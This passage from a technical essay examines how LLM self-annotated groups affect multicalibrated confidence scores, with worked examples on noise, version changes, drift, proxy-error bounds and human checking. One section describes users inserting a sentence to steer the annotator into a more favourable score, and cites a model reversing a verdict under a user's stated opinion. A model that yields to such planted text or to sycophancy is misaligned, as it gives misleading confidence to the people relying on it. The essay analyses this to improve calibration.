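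Rewording the question has a larger effect. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model wrote three new versions of the instructions for labelling work tasks as exposed to automation or not, and between 11% and 16% of the labels changed. Rewording can also push answers in one direction, while there is no obvious reason for rounding to do so. When *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters assigned to the options "flag" and "do not flag" on a set of ethics cases, Gemma-2-9B's false alarms fell from 26% to 4% and its misses rose from 6% to 46%.

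Asking the opposite question can also produce inconsistent answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always said no to both. Replacing "Is this prompt ambiguous?" with "Is this prompt clear?" may therefore change which prompts are grouped together, as well as swapping the names of the two groups.

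Other text in the prompt can also change a model's answer. To save money, people often put many cases in one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had models grade 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Assigning the items to new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for models with 14 to 32 billion. On an easier task, star ratings of reviews, the smaller models changed 2.9% to 3.9% of their decisions.

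Asking about items in batches also shifts the model's answers systematically. On the two harder tasks, even the majority answer from fifteen random batches differed from the answer for the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. A provider that annotates its calibration sample in batches and new cases one at a time therefore uses two different rules for group membership.

A system can ask whether a question needs specialist knowledge before the model answers, or afterwards, with the model's answer in the context. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes both arrangements for confidence estimates, but there seem to be no published figures on how often yes-or-no annotations differ between them. They probably do differ, at least for questions about the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that models accepted their own answers at significantly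 different rates depending on whether the reasoning was visible.

### Random replies do not break the guarantee

This noise doesn't affect the proof if it was present in the same form when the system annotated the calibration sample. Let *R* be everything random about a reply, such as the sampling draw or the other requests on the server. A case is now the pair (*X*, *R*), where *X* is the prompt and answer as before. *X* and *R* together determine the reply, so *g(X, R)* is an ordinary group function and the proof applies to it. The result extends to new cases if their pairs come from the same source, which means the same model, settings, wording and surrounding text.

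Take the earlier 1,000 answers, where the 400 yes cases were 60% correct and the 600 no cases 90% correct. Now suppose each reply flips with a probability of 10%, regardless of whether the answer is right. The yes group loses 40 cases and gains 60 from the other side:

- Yes: 360 + 60 = 420 cases, of which 216 + 54 = 270 are correct, or 64.3%.
- No: 540 + 40 = 580 cases, of which 486 + 24 = 510 are correct, or 87.9%.

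Scores of 0.643 and 0.879 are calibrated in both groups. Each group now contains some of the other's cases, so these scores are less informative than 0.6 and 0.9, and the mean squared error rises from 0.150 to 0.158. At a flip rate of 50%, the groups would be useless and the error would return to 0.172.

Noise can also make the procedure stop before it corrects an error. Without flips, the no group's share times its squared bias was 0.006, just above the tolerance of 0.005. With flips, it is 0.58 × 0.079² = 0.0036, so the procedure would leave that group at 0.8 unless someone lowered the tolerance to, say, 0.003.

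The guarantee does fail if the noise appears only after the scores are fitted. Suppose a provider fits scores of 0.6 for yes cases and 0.9 for no cases at temperature zero, then switches on sampling, which flips 10% of the answers. The score for yes cases is now 4.3 percentage points too low, and the score for no cases is 2.1 points too high. The average score is still close to the overall accuracy (77.4% against 78%), so a check that ignores the groups would probably miss these errors.

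The system must also use a single reply for all of a question's patches. During fitting, each case has one entry in the group table. If the live system asked again before each patch, the model could answer no before the yes patch and yes before the no patch. The case would then receive neither patch and keep a score of 0.8, which no calibration case had at the end of fitting.

### What the user loses

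Calibration is measured across all the cases that receive a score, so it doesn't show whether one case would get the same score on repeated queries. In the example with flips, the answer to a specialist question gets 0.643 nine times out of ten and 0.879 one time in ten. Two queries about the same answer therefore have a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% chance of giving different scores. If the system hides answers that score below 0.7, this answer will appear on some queries and not on others.

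*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) raises the same problem for student advice. Someone who asks the same question twice can get two different recommendations, and nobody can check the logs by running the query again.

Users can also break the calibration. If they score every answer three times and keep the highest score, they end up with 0.879 for about 27% of the specialist questions instead of 10%. Only 85.4% of all answers that receive 0.879 at least once are correct. Taking the highest of three scores is a different random procedure from the one the scores were fitted to.

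### Making replies steadier

The simplest remedy is to store the reply and reuse it when the same case comes back. The fitted scores remain valid because the first reply still comes from the original procedure. But storage only makes the score repeatable. A specialist question that happened to get a no keeps its score of 0.879, and changing one word of the prompt may trigger a new query.

Majority votes reduce the noise itself. The table assumes independent flips at 10% and scores fitted to the voted replies.

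| Replies per case | Yes group | No group | Mean squared error | Chance that two queries differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, no flips | 60.0% correct | 90.0% correct | 0.150 | 0% |
| One | 64.3% correct | 87.9% correct | 0.158 | 18% |
| Majority of three | 61.2% correct | 89.4% correct | 0.152 | 5.4% |
| Majority of five | 60.4% correct | 89.8% correct | 0.151 | 1.7% |

In practice, voting helps less than this because flips are concentrated in a few close cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists flip rates for GPT-4o-mini from 0% on some questions to 46% on others. An average flip rate of 10% could come from 200 questions on which yes and no are equally likely and 800 on which the answer never changes, and then no number of votes would settle the 200.

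Voting also can't remove a cause that all the replies share. When Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine different orders and took the majority, 52% to 60% of the flips between batches remained, because each batch still contained the same 25 items. Voting across different wordings can reduce flips that come from the wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o mini sort questions by type using 20 equivalent prompts, and accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%. Majority votes over ten prompts made the labels much more consistent. As with any other change to the replies, the provider has to use the same voting procedure for the calibration sample.

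### Using the probability of yes

A system can avoid the randomness of sampled answers by using the model's probability of "yes" as a fractional membership. A case with a probability of 0.9 then counts as nine tenths of a member. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* defines group functions that take any value between 0 and 1, and notes that existing online algorithms achieve the same rates for them as for yes-or-no groups.

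The patching argument needs only a small change. Take the cases that share a score, write *w* for a case's membership and *e* for its label minus its score, and let the patch add *c* × *w* to the score. With averages over all cases, counting those at other scores as zero, the squared error changes by

−2*c* × E[*we*] + *c*² × E[*w*²].

The best choice is *c* = E[*we*] / E[*w*²], which lowers the error by E[*we*]² / E[*w*²]. If every *w* is 0 or 1, the reduction is the group's share times its squared bias. A patch now gives different cases different scores, so the rounding step matters more.

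Suppose the 10% flips came from sampling, so that the probability of yes is 0.9 for the 400 specialist questions and 0.1 for the other 600. Use that probability as membership in the yes group, and one minus it as membership in the no group. The regression on group membership described earlier then finds offsets of −0.2375 for the yes group and +0.1375 for the no group. A specialist question gets

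0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2375 + 0.1 × 0.1375 = 0.6,

and the others get 0.9. Fractional membership has recovered the noise-free scores, and a user who asks again gets the same number.

The probabilities are only nearly the same from run to run. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured them and found that they vary, mostly when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9. But a change of 0.02 in the probability of yes moves the score here by only 0.0075, whereas a flipped reply moves it by 0.3.

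The guarantee also becomes weaker in one respect, since it covers averages weighted by membership and doesn't ensure the right score for cases where the probability of yes is near 0.5. The regression gives them 0.75, halfway between 0.6 and 0.9, even if the model gets most of them wrong. A provider who worries about such cases can add an ordinary group for cases where that probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

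Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, but we can use the share of yes answers among several replies instead. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of yes depends on which reasoning it happened to write.

### A new version of the model

Changing the model can change far more answers than asking the same model again. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review submissions to a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6 on 183 randomly drawn papers. In a smaller sample of 22 papers, 15 switched between accept and reject when the version changed, but only one switched when either version was run twice. A difference remained even when both versions were told to accept about 30% of papers.

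The direction of such changes is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the sign and size of the shift in essay grades varied even within one model family. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of neighbouring open models as reviewers of research proposals. Switching to the newer model replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. One new version, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

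Suppose a new annotator says yes to 250 of the 1,000 questions, while the answers and initial scores stay the same. Half of the answers to those 250 questions are correct, as are 655 of the other 750 answers (87.3%).

| | Cases | Correct | Old score | Error of the old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New annotator says yes | 250 | 50.0% | 0.6 | 10 points too high |
| New annotator says no | 750 | 87.3% | 0.9 | 2.7 points too high |

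The average score rises from 0.78 to 0.825, although the model's answers are no better. The mean squared error still falls slightly, from 0.150 to 0.1485, because the new annotator identifies doubtful answers better than the old one. A provider that tracked only the squared error would conclude the upgrade had gone well. Refitting gives scores of 0.5 and 0.873 and lowers the error further, to 0.145.

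The old scores still formally meet the tolerance of 0.005, which allows a typical error of 14 points in a group of 250. This is luck, because the proof does not limit the error after the annotator changes, and a different new version could have produced much larger errors.

Refitting takes fairly little work if only the annotator has changed. The provider sends the calibration cases to the new version and reruns the patches with the old labels. But in strict self-annotation, an upgrade changes the answers, the initial scores and the groups together, and the new answers need new labels. A separate annotator with downloadable weights avoids this, because the provider can keep it unchanged indefinitely.

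Providers may not know that the version has changed. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI offered dated model versions through its interface, while Anthropic and Google did not. Old versions also disappear. One Gemini model that Ayyagari planned to test was withdrawn during the study.

A simple check is to send the same stored cases to the annotator every week and compare the replies. In the example, at least 150 of 1,000 replies must have changed, so a sample of 200 cases would show about 30 changes or more. Rounding alone would change about 2% of the replies, or four in the sample. The check needs no labels, but the provider can't use it to work out what the new scores should be.

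### New users and new prompts

The share of yes replies can also fall because people have started asking different questions. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that new users change the incoming cases but not the stored ones, so a change in the replies to stored cases must come from the model.

The scores can stay calibrated when the share of specialist questions changes, but a change in the mix within a group can make them wrong. If the 400 specialist questions are half medicine, with 80% correct, and half law, with 40% correct, then 0.6 is the right score for the group. If three quarters of them later concern law, only 50% are correct and 0.6 is too high. An extra annotation question about law would have protected the scores against this change.

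A group for each topic still doesn't protect every combination of topics. Suppose the model gets 90% of clear mathematics questions right, 90% of ambiguous questions on other subjects, and 50% of ambiguous mathematics questions. With equal numbers of each, a score of 0.7 matches the average accuracy in both the mathematics group and the ambiguous group. But for new users who ask only ambiguous mathematics questions, that score is 20 percentage points too high. To correct this, the provider would need a group for ambiguous mathematics questions.

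The hardest case is a user who writes prompts to get a certain score. Detommaso and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees. Annotation is an obvious target for such a user because the annotator reads text the user wrote. Adding a sentence such as "This is a simple everyday question" might turn a yes into a no and raise the score from 0.6 to 0.9.

A user's opinion can change a model's answer quite easily. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable in all 21 trial runs to pour water on an open wound to clean it. Adding one line with a user's fairly confident opinion changed the verdict to "wrong".

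If users moved 100 of the 400 specialist questions into the no group, those answers would have a score of 0.9 but be right only 60% of the time. The group's overall accuracy would be much closer to the score, with 600 of 700 answers correct, or 85.7%. Refitting on the new prompts would correct the group's average until users found another sentence that worked. The online methods described earlier stay calibrated even against an adversary, but they need feedback on whether each answer was right soon after scoring it, and a service that answers questions for the public rarely gets that feedback.

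## When the model's yes is wrong

The guarantee covers the prompts the model labels as medical, but a hospital needs it to cover the prompts that are actually medical. More consistent replies don't remove this difference, because a model can give the same wrong reply every time.

How much of the guarantee carries over from the annotated group to the true group depends on how often the model mislabels a case and how well it answers the mislabeled cases.

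### Two hundred ambiguous questions

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous. When asked whether each question is ambiguous, the model says yes for 120 of those 200 and no for the other 880 questions. It answers 50% of the 120 correctly, but only 20% of the 80 ambiguous questions it missed.

| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous and flagged | 120 | 60 | 50% | 0.50 |
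| Ambiguous but missed | 80 | 16 | 20% | 0.836 |
| Clear | 800 | 720 | 90% | 0.836 |

The system cannot distinguish the missed questions from the clear ones, so it gives all 880 the same score, 0.836, which is the fraction answered correctly (736 of 880). The scores are therefore exactly calibrated on both the flagged and the unflagged cases. But on the 200 questions that really are ambiguous, the mean score is 0.63 and only 38% of the answers are right.

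The entire 25-point gap comes from the missed questions. They make up 40% of the true group and their score is 0.636 too high, which produces a gap of 0.4 × 0.636 ≈ 0.25. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the model's accuracy on those 80 questions. The table shows the gap at different levels of that accuracy, with the scores refitted each time.

| Accuracy on the 80 missed questions | Score for unflagged cases | Mean score on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Gap |
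|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as on clear questions | 0.900 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 points |
| 50%, as on flagged questions | 0.864 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 15 points |
| 20% | 0.836 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 25 points |
| 0% | 0.818 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 33 points |

If the model handles the missed questions as well as clear ones, missing them does no harm. If it misses ambiguous questions at random, the missed ones are as hard as the flagged ones and the gap is 15 points. The gap rises to 25 points if the model tends to overlook ambiguity in the same questions it answers badly.

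A provider can't tell from the calibration sample which of these possibilities is true. The sample shows that 84% of unflagged answers are correct, but that figure would be the same if the model had flagged every ambiguous question and were worse at answering clear ones.

A larger sample wouldn't help either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes this point about studies that use language models to label text. Nearly random labelling errors mostly make relationships look weaker than they are, which standard methods can correct, but systematically correlated errors bias estimates however much data there is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that results can be biased even when labels are highly accurate overall, and gives consistent misclassification of certain topics as an example of systematic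 error.

### A limit on the error in the true group

Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how large the error in the true group can get. They studied fairness when data on race or sex is missing and researchers must use a trained predictor to infer who belongs to each group. They call the predicted group a proxy, and an annotated group is a proxy in the same sense.

Write *g* for membership in the true group and *ĝ* for membership in the annotated group. The bound concerns the size-weighted error, E[*g* × (*f* − *Y*)], which is the group's share of all cases multiplied by its bias. Adding and subtracting the same quantity for the annotated group gives

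E[*g* × (*f* − *Y*)] = E[*ĝ* × (*f* − *Y*)] + E[(*g* − *ĝ*) × (*f* − *Y*)].

The first term on the right is the error on the annotated group, which the patches control. In the second term, *g* − *ĝ* is zero wherever the model's reply is right, so only mislabelled cases count. There are two ways to limit their contribution:

- A score and a label never differ by more than 1, so the term is at most the share of mislabelled cases. That share is the annotation error.
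- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The square of *g* − *ĝ* averages to the annotation error, and the square of *f* − *Y* averages to the mean squared error.

Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies:

error on the true group ≤ error on the annotated group + min(annotation error, √(mean squared error × annotation error)).

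The square root is smaller when the mean squared error is below the annotation error, that is, when the score predicts correctness better than the annotator predicts membership. If the mean squared error is 0.02 and the annotation error is 0.08, the square root reduces the extra term from 0.08 to 0.04.

For multicalibration, Bharti and colleagues take the absolute error at each score value and add these up, so that errors at different scores can't cancel. The same argument works at each value and gives the same extra term. The tolerance α used so far limits squared errors instead, so a score that meets it has a size-weighted absolute error of at most √α, or about 0.07 for α = 0.005.

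These errors are weighted by group size, so the average error inside the group is the weighted error divided by the group's share. In the ambiguity example, the annotation error is 80 / 1,000 = 0.08 and the mean squared error is 0.15, so the extra term is 0.08. Dividing by the group's 20% share gives 0.40, so the bound allows a gap of 40 points, while the actual gap is 25.

Because the bound divides the annotation error by the group's share of cases, it is useless for rare groups unless the annotator is extremely accurate. Fedorova and colleagues' annotator found an unresolved contradiction in 3% of cases. If that were the true share, a model that always answered no would be right 97% of the time, for an annotation error of only 0.03. The division would then give 0.03 / 0.03 = 1, so the bound would allow any error.

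The proof makes no assumption about which cases the annotator gets wrong, so it holds even if the annotator is the model that wrote the answers and it mislabels the same cases it answers wrongly. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst case, in which every mislabelled answer is scored as badly as possible.

### Certified levels on survey data and X-rays

Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on three tasks. Two use 2018 survey data on about 200,000 people in California to predict who earns more than $50,000 (ACSIncome) and which low-income people have public health insurance (ACSPublicCoverage). The third uses 127,118 chest X-rays from CheXpert to detect fluid around the lungs. In each task, they hid some attributes, trained proxies for them on separate data, and patched the score on the proxy groups.

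The certified level is the bound for the worst group, so a lower number is a stronger guarantee.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Highest proxy error listed in the main results | Certified level before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Race | 12.2% (white women) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Sex | 7.9% (women) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| CheXpert | Race and sex | 9.2% (white patients) | 0.42 | 0.13 |

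The researchers had the true attributes and confirmed that the actual errors were below the certified levels. Most of what remains after patching is probably the proxies' own error, since patches can improve the score but not the proxies. The levels are also weighted by group size, so if women make up half of the people in ACSPublicCoverage, a level of 0.09 allows an average error of 0.18 among them.

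All these figures are for decision trees, which started out badly calibrated. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network had certified levels of 0.11 and 0.12 before patching, which hardly changed them.

These are tabular and imaging tasks with proxies trained on examples of the true attribute. Sex was fairly easy to guess in the insurance data because one column recorded whether a person had given birth in the past year. A language model asked whether a prompt is ambiguous usually hasn't been trained on such examples, so the levels don't predict how well self-annotation would work.

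### Do models overlook what they get wrong?

A model may plausibly fail to flag ambiguity in the same questions it answers wrongly. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) criticises methods that look for ambiguity by having a model rephrase the question. To rephrase a question, the model must first understand it, and understanding an ambiguous question means settling on one reading. The model may then find nothing ambiguous, and will answer according to that reading. If the answer key uses another reading, the missed flag and the wrong answer have the same cause.

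In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, whether each of 1,000 AmbigQA questions was ambiguous. Human annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous. Most of the models caught 60% to 80% of these when asked, but almost never requested clarification when simply told to answer.

GPT-4, the exception, identified 15% of the ambiguous questions, or 27% when given relevant Wikipedia passages, and about 90% of the clear ones. Without the passages, its annotation error was about 53%, higher than the 42.5% from calling every question ambiguous. A calibrated score has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound would allow an average error of up to 0.63 on the ambiguous questions.

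The other models mostly had the opposite fault and flagged many clear questions. That also weakens the guarantee, because the flagged group's accuracy then reflects clear questions as well as ambiguous ones. Suppose the model in the earlier example also flags 120 clear questions and answers 90% of them correctly. The flagged group's accuracy rises to 70%, so the ambiguous questions in it get a score of 0.70 even though the model answers only half of them correctly. The gap on truly ambiguous questions grows from 25 to 37 points.

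The models in Su and Cardie's test were also less accurate on ambiguous questions, averaging 46% compared with 54% on clear ones, which makes ambiguity a useful group. But the published results don't show separate accuracy figures for the ambiguous questions a model recognized as ambiguous and those it missed, a comparison that would reveal a shared blind spot.

Su and Cardie found that models notice some kinds of ambiguity more than others. When a model correctly flagged a question as ambiguous, it was more likely than a human to explain that several people or things share a name, and less likely to mention scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. If models also miss ambiguity of scope more often than other kinds, their misses are not random.

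The evidence on difficulty is more direct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models and model settings rate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and college-admission exams, and separately had them answer the questions. On average, a question that a model got wrong had a higher difficulty rating than one it got right 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best model, GPT-5, reached 67%.

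A model's wrong answers are therefore spread almost evenly over the questions it rates easy and those it rates hard, so a group based on these ratings would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. But Li and colleagues asked how hard the questions would be for students, and they showed the models the correct answers. A provider would more likely ask whether a question is hard without revealing the answer, and the results might be better.

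The true group may also be the wrong target. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were easy for the models, meaning that more than 90% of the models answered each one correctly. Even perfect labels for what students find hard would therefore be a poor guide to a model's own mistakes.

Surface features can influence the labels too. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model sorted 378 data-science questions into easy, medium and hard. Questions with harder labels tended to be longer, had longer answer options and more often contained digits. A short trick question would probably be labeled easy, and a wrong answer to it would then get too high a score.

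A model can probably judge a question's topic more easily than its ambiguity or difficulty, since the wording usually reveals the topic. There seems to be no published count of how often a model both mislabels a question's topic and answers the question wrongly, although MMLU's official subjects can be used to measure calibration on true topics.

### A second model as the annotator

Using a different model to annotate should reduce shared errors, but it probably won't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Agreement was considerably higher for accurate models and for models that shared a developer or base architecture. Choosing an annotator from another family, as Fedorova and colleagues did, avoids one of these causes, but choosing a more capable annotator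 may bring back some of the agreement.

Similar results exist for models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, those ten are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different providers. A majority vote among several annotators would therefore correct fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

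Even a different type of system may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used a lot of reasoning. The cause could be shared training data, unwritten grading conventions unavailable to the automated judges, or disagreement among the human graders, but the data were not enough to tell which.

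In Li and colleagues' study, the models' judgments of exam difficulty agreed more with one another than with the students' results. If one model judges a hard question to be easy, another may well do the same.

All this evidence is indirect, because it concerns two models making the same mistake on the same task. A shared blind spot here means that one model mislabels a question and another answers it wrongly. Both errors could happen because the models misread the question in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured how often this occurs.

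### Capturing the error instead of the group

Bharti and colleagues' bound treats every mislabelled case alike, though the first row of the table above shows that some of them are harmless. The theorem in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* accounts for this by separating the system's uncertainty about group membership from its uncertainty about the score's errors.

The theorem starts from a representation, which is whatever the calibration procedure can observe about a case. In the paper this consists of an embedding of the two answers plus the judge's initial score. For self-annotation, it would be the model's yes-or-no replies and the initial score. The theorem looks at one band of adjusted scores at a time, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and uses four quantities, each a typical (root-mean-square) size:

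| | Errors in the score | Membership in the true group |
|---|---|---|
| What the representation doesn't reveal | λ | φ |
| What it reveals but the procedure hasn't used | χ | ψ |

Within the band, the bias in the true group is at most

(calibration slack + P(band) × (λφ + χψ)) / P(group and band).

The slack is the small error that the tolerance permits. The other two terms are products, so each is small if either of its factors is small. If the replies determine exactly who belongs to the group, φ is zero and λ doesn't matter. If they account for all the systematic error in the score, λ is zero, and the group is protected even if the system cannot identify which cases belong to it.

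In the ambiguity example, 9.1% of the 880 unflagged questions are ambiguous, so φ = √(0.091 × 0.909) = 0.287. Suppose each of these missed questions has a 20% chance of a correct answer and each clear one has a 90% chance. Then λ is 0.7 × 0.287 = 0.201. The procedure has used all the information in the flag, so the slack and the second product are zero. The bound is 0.201 × 0.287 / 0.091 = 0.636, which is exactly the error on the missed questions. If the model had answered those questions as well as the clear ones, λ and the bound would both be zero.

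The calculation depends on the assumption about chances. If the question and the written answer determine whether the answer is correct, each chance is 0 or 1, λ rises to 0.37, and the bound exceeds 1. The theorem is more informative in its original setting, where people can disagree about which of two answers is better, than for factual answers that are either right or wrong.

No proof could remove the first product from the bound in general. The paper shows this with a group about which the representation reveals nothing. Suppose the group contains 20% of the cases and all its answers are correct, while 37.5% of the other answers are. Overall, half the answers are correct. If the procedure sees the same representation for every case, it can do no better than to score every case 0.5. That score is perfectly calibrated, but it is 50 percentage points too low for the group, which is exactly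 the error the bound gives.

Adding true membership to the representation makes φ and ψ zero, which leaves only the slack. In the paper's main experiments, this lowered the average error for every bias and dataset tested. Error fell most for groups defined by which answer is longer. On PKU, a dataset of 73,900 comparisons about safety-related prompts, a cumulative measure of calibration error fell from 5.6% to 2.8%. On PPE, with 10,200 comparisons, it fell from 7.5% to 4.0%. A system can compute answer length exactly for any new pair, but there is no such rule for deciding whether a question is ambiguous.

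On PKU, calibration seems to have protected groups whose membership the representation could not predict. The representation predicted whether an answer had appeared first or second no better than chance, yet calibrating without these position groups still reduced the error in them from 12.3% to 2.8%. Including the groups lowered it only to 2.6%. The paper attributes this to small error terms in the theorem. A simpler explanation may be that the position groups are close to random halves of the data, so they have the same error as the whole dataset and correcting the overall error corrects them too. That explanation would not apply to a shared blind spot, because the missed questions are far from a random sample.

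### Checking membership by hand

People can check which cases truly belong to a group, but only for a sample. A new prompt arrives without a human judgement, so the live system still has to rely on the model's answer.

This limits what human labels can repair. Suppose a provider learns from a sample that scores on truly ambiguous questions are 25 points too high, and tries to correct this by changing the two scores. The average score will be right for both ambiguous and clear questions only if unflagged cases get 0.90 and flagged cases get 0.033. The average over ambiguous questions is then (120 × 0.033 + 80 × 0.90) / 200 = 0.38, the correct value. But half the answers given that 0.033 score are correct, and the mean squared error rises from 0.150 to 0.180.

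The real remedy is a better annotator. If a reworded question or a different model also caught 40 of the 80 missed questions, with the same 20% accuracy on them, the refitted scores would be 0.425 and 0.867, and the gap on ambiguous questions would shrink from 25 to 13 points. Human labels show which wording or model is better and where the remaining misses are. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and identify the mistakes that judges share.

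The provider's choice of sample can hide the annotator's mistakes. In the example, all the mistakes are among the questions the annotator didn't flag, so a reviewer who checked only the 120 flagged questions would find that they are all ambiguous and conclude that the annotator is perfect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem in content moderation. If a model makes more mistakes on high-risk posts, error rates from a convenience sample will be misleading, so the posts used to check the model must come from the same random sampling scheme as the measurement.

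Finding the questions the model misses takes many checks when the group is rare. If 1% of questions belong to the group and the model misses half of them, checking 1,000 unflagged questions would turn up about five misses.

A random sample can also measure the actual gap instead of a worst case. *Metric Match* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a large set of automated ones. Applied here, it would estimate separately the two terms in the equation that began the proof:

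- E[*ĝ* × (*f* − *Y*)], the error on the annotated group, from the whole calibration sample;
- E[(*g* − *ĝ*) × (*f* − *Y*)], the effect of mislabelling, from the cases that people have checked.

Suppose the calibration sample has 10,000 cases in the same proportions as the example, and people check 200 of them at random. About 16 of those 200 will be ambiguous questions that the model missed. The estimated gap would be 25 points with a standard error of about 7, taking the group's share as known. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 9.5 points, and people would need to check about 340 cases to match the estimate that also uses the model's replies.

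This estimate needs membership and correctness labels for the same cases. Bharti and colleagues' bound can use one sample with correctness labels and another with membership labels, so the people who judge ambiguity don't need to know whether any answer was right. But we can't tell from separate samples whether the two kinds of mistake occur together, so the bound has to cover the worst case.

Human checks don't have to be equally likely for every case. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method called DSL that gives valid results however biased the model's labels are. It requires only that the provider knows the probability that a human will check each case, and that none of these probabilities is close to zero. A provider could check half of the prompts that look suspicious and a tenth of the rest, then count each checked suspicious prompt twice and each other checked prompt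 ten times. Replacing the model's labels with human ones only in the checked cases is not enough, because the errors in the unchecked cases remain.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts label 5% to 10% of a corpus, or 500 to 1,000 of 10,000 cases, using the same written instructions as the model. The shared instructions matter because people also disagree about what counts as ambiguous, and without an agreed definition there is no true group to measure.

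### When correctness labels are missing

A provider may have the opposite problem, with plenty of group annotations but few reliable correctness labels. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to measure and correct calibration errors within groups in several such situations. Their method handles missing or indirect correctness labels but doesn't address wrong group membership.

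In one situation, the provider has some answers known to be correct and a large collection of answers with no labels. It also knows the overall accuracy. The fraction of all cases that are both in a group and correct is then

overall accuracy × the group's share of the correct answers.

In the ambiguity example, the overall accuracy is 79.6%, and flagged questions account for 7.5% of the correct answers. Multiplying the two shows that correctly answered flagged questions make up 6% of all cases. Flagged questions make up 12% of all cases, so half of the answers to them are correct. The provider can calculate this without any answers labelled wrong. The group's calibration error is that 6% minus the group's average score multiplied by its 12% share of cases. Restricting both terms to cases with a certain score gives the error at that score.

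Futami and Ishida can do without individual labels if there are two collections of answers with different known accuracies. Suppose the model flags 9.7% of the questions in a collection where 90% of the answers are correct, and 16.3% in one where 60% are correct. Solving two equations with two unknowns gives the flag rates, which are 7.5% for questions the model answers correctly and about 29% for those it answers wrongly. The same approach gives the calibration error. In their experiments with real data, estimates from weak labels could track those from full labels, and patches based on weak labels could improve calibration.

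The assumptions are strong. If there are two collections, the correct answers in one must resemble the correct answers in the other, and so must the wrong answers. If there is a set of known correct answers, it must be a random sample of all the correct ones. Answers that users rate thumbs-up would probably not be a random sample, because people are more likely to confirm answers they can easily check.

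If the assumptions hold, the formula works for any group, including one that people have judged by hand. A provider could take a random sample of confirmed answers and another of all answers, then ask reviewers which questions in each are ambiguous. In the example, they would mark about 9.5% of the questions in the first sample and 20% in the second as ambiguous. The accuracy on truly ambiguous questions is then 0.796 × 0.095 / 0.20 = 0.38. With 200 questions in each sample, the standard error is about ten points, which is small enough to show that a mean score of 0.63 is too high.

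## What self-annotated groups add in practice

A score can stay within its calibration tolerance in every annotated group and still be no more useful than an ordinary calibrated score. Groups help only if they separate cases where the score is too high from cases where it is too low. The most direct evidence on whether a model's yes-or-no answers do this comes from the 2024 and 2026 systems.

### When extra groups can lower the error

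Fedorova and colleagues state a condition that added groups must meet. Suppose a provider needs calibration on certain topics and is thinking of adding other groups. It first runs the patching procedure on the topics alone and notes the value of each patch, which is the set's share of all cases times its squared bias. The added groups can lower the final error only if at least one of these is true:

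- At some step, a patch on an added group would have had a higher value than the topic patch that the procedure chose.
- After the last topic patch, some added group still exceeds the tolerance.

If neither is true, the procedure makes the same patches and stops at the same point with or without the added groups, so the scores are identical.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with a score of 0.8, a single group of all cases triggers no patch at a tolerance of 0.005. Adding a second group, the 400 questions that the model says need specialist knowledge, triggers one because the patch for that group has a value of 0.016. For 400 questions picked at random, the value would be only about 0.4 × 0.02² = 0.00016. At a tolerance of 0.02, the specialist group would not trigger a patch either.

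The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the earlier example with three kinds of case, a group containing all the cases met the condition and still raised the final error.

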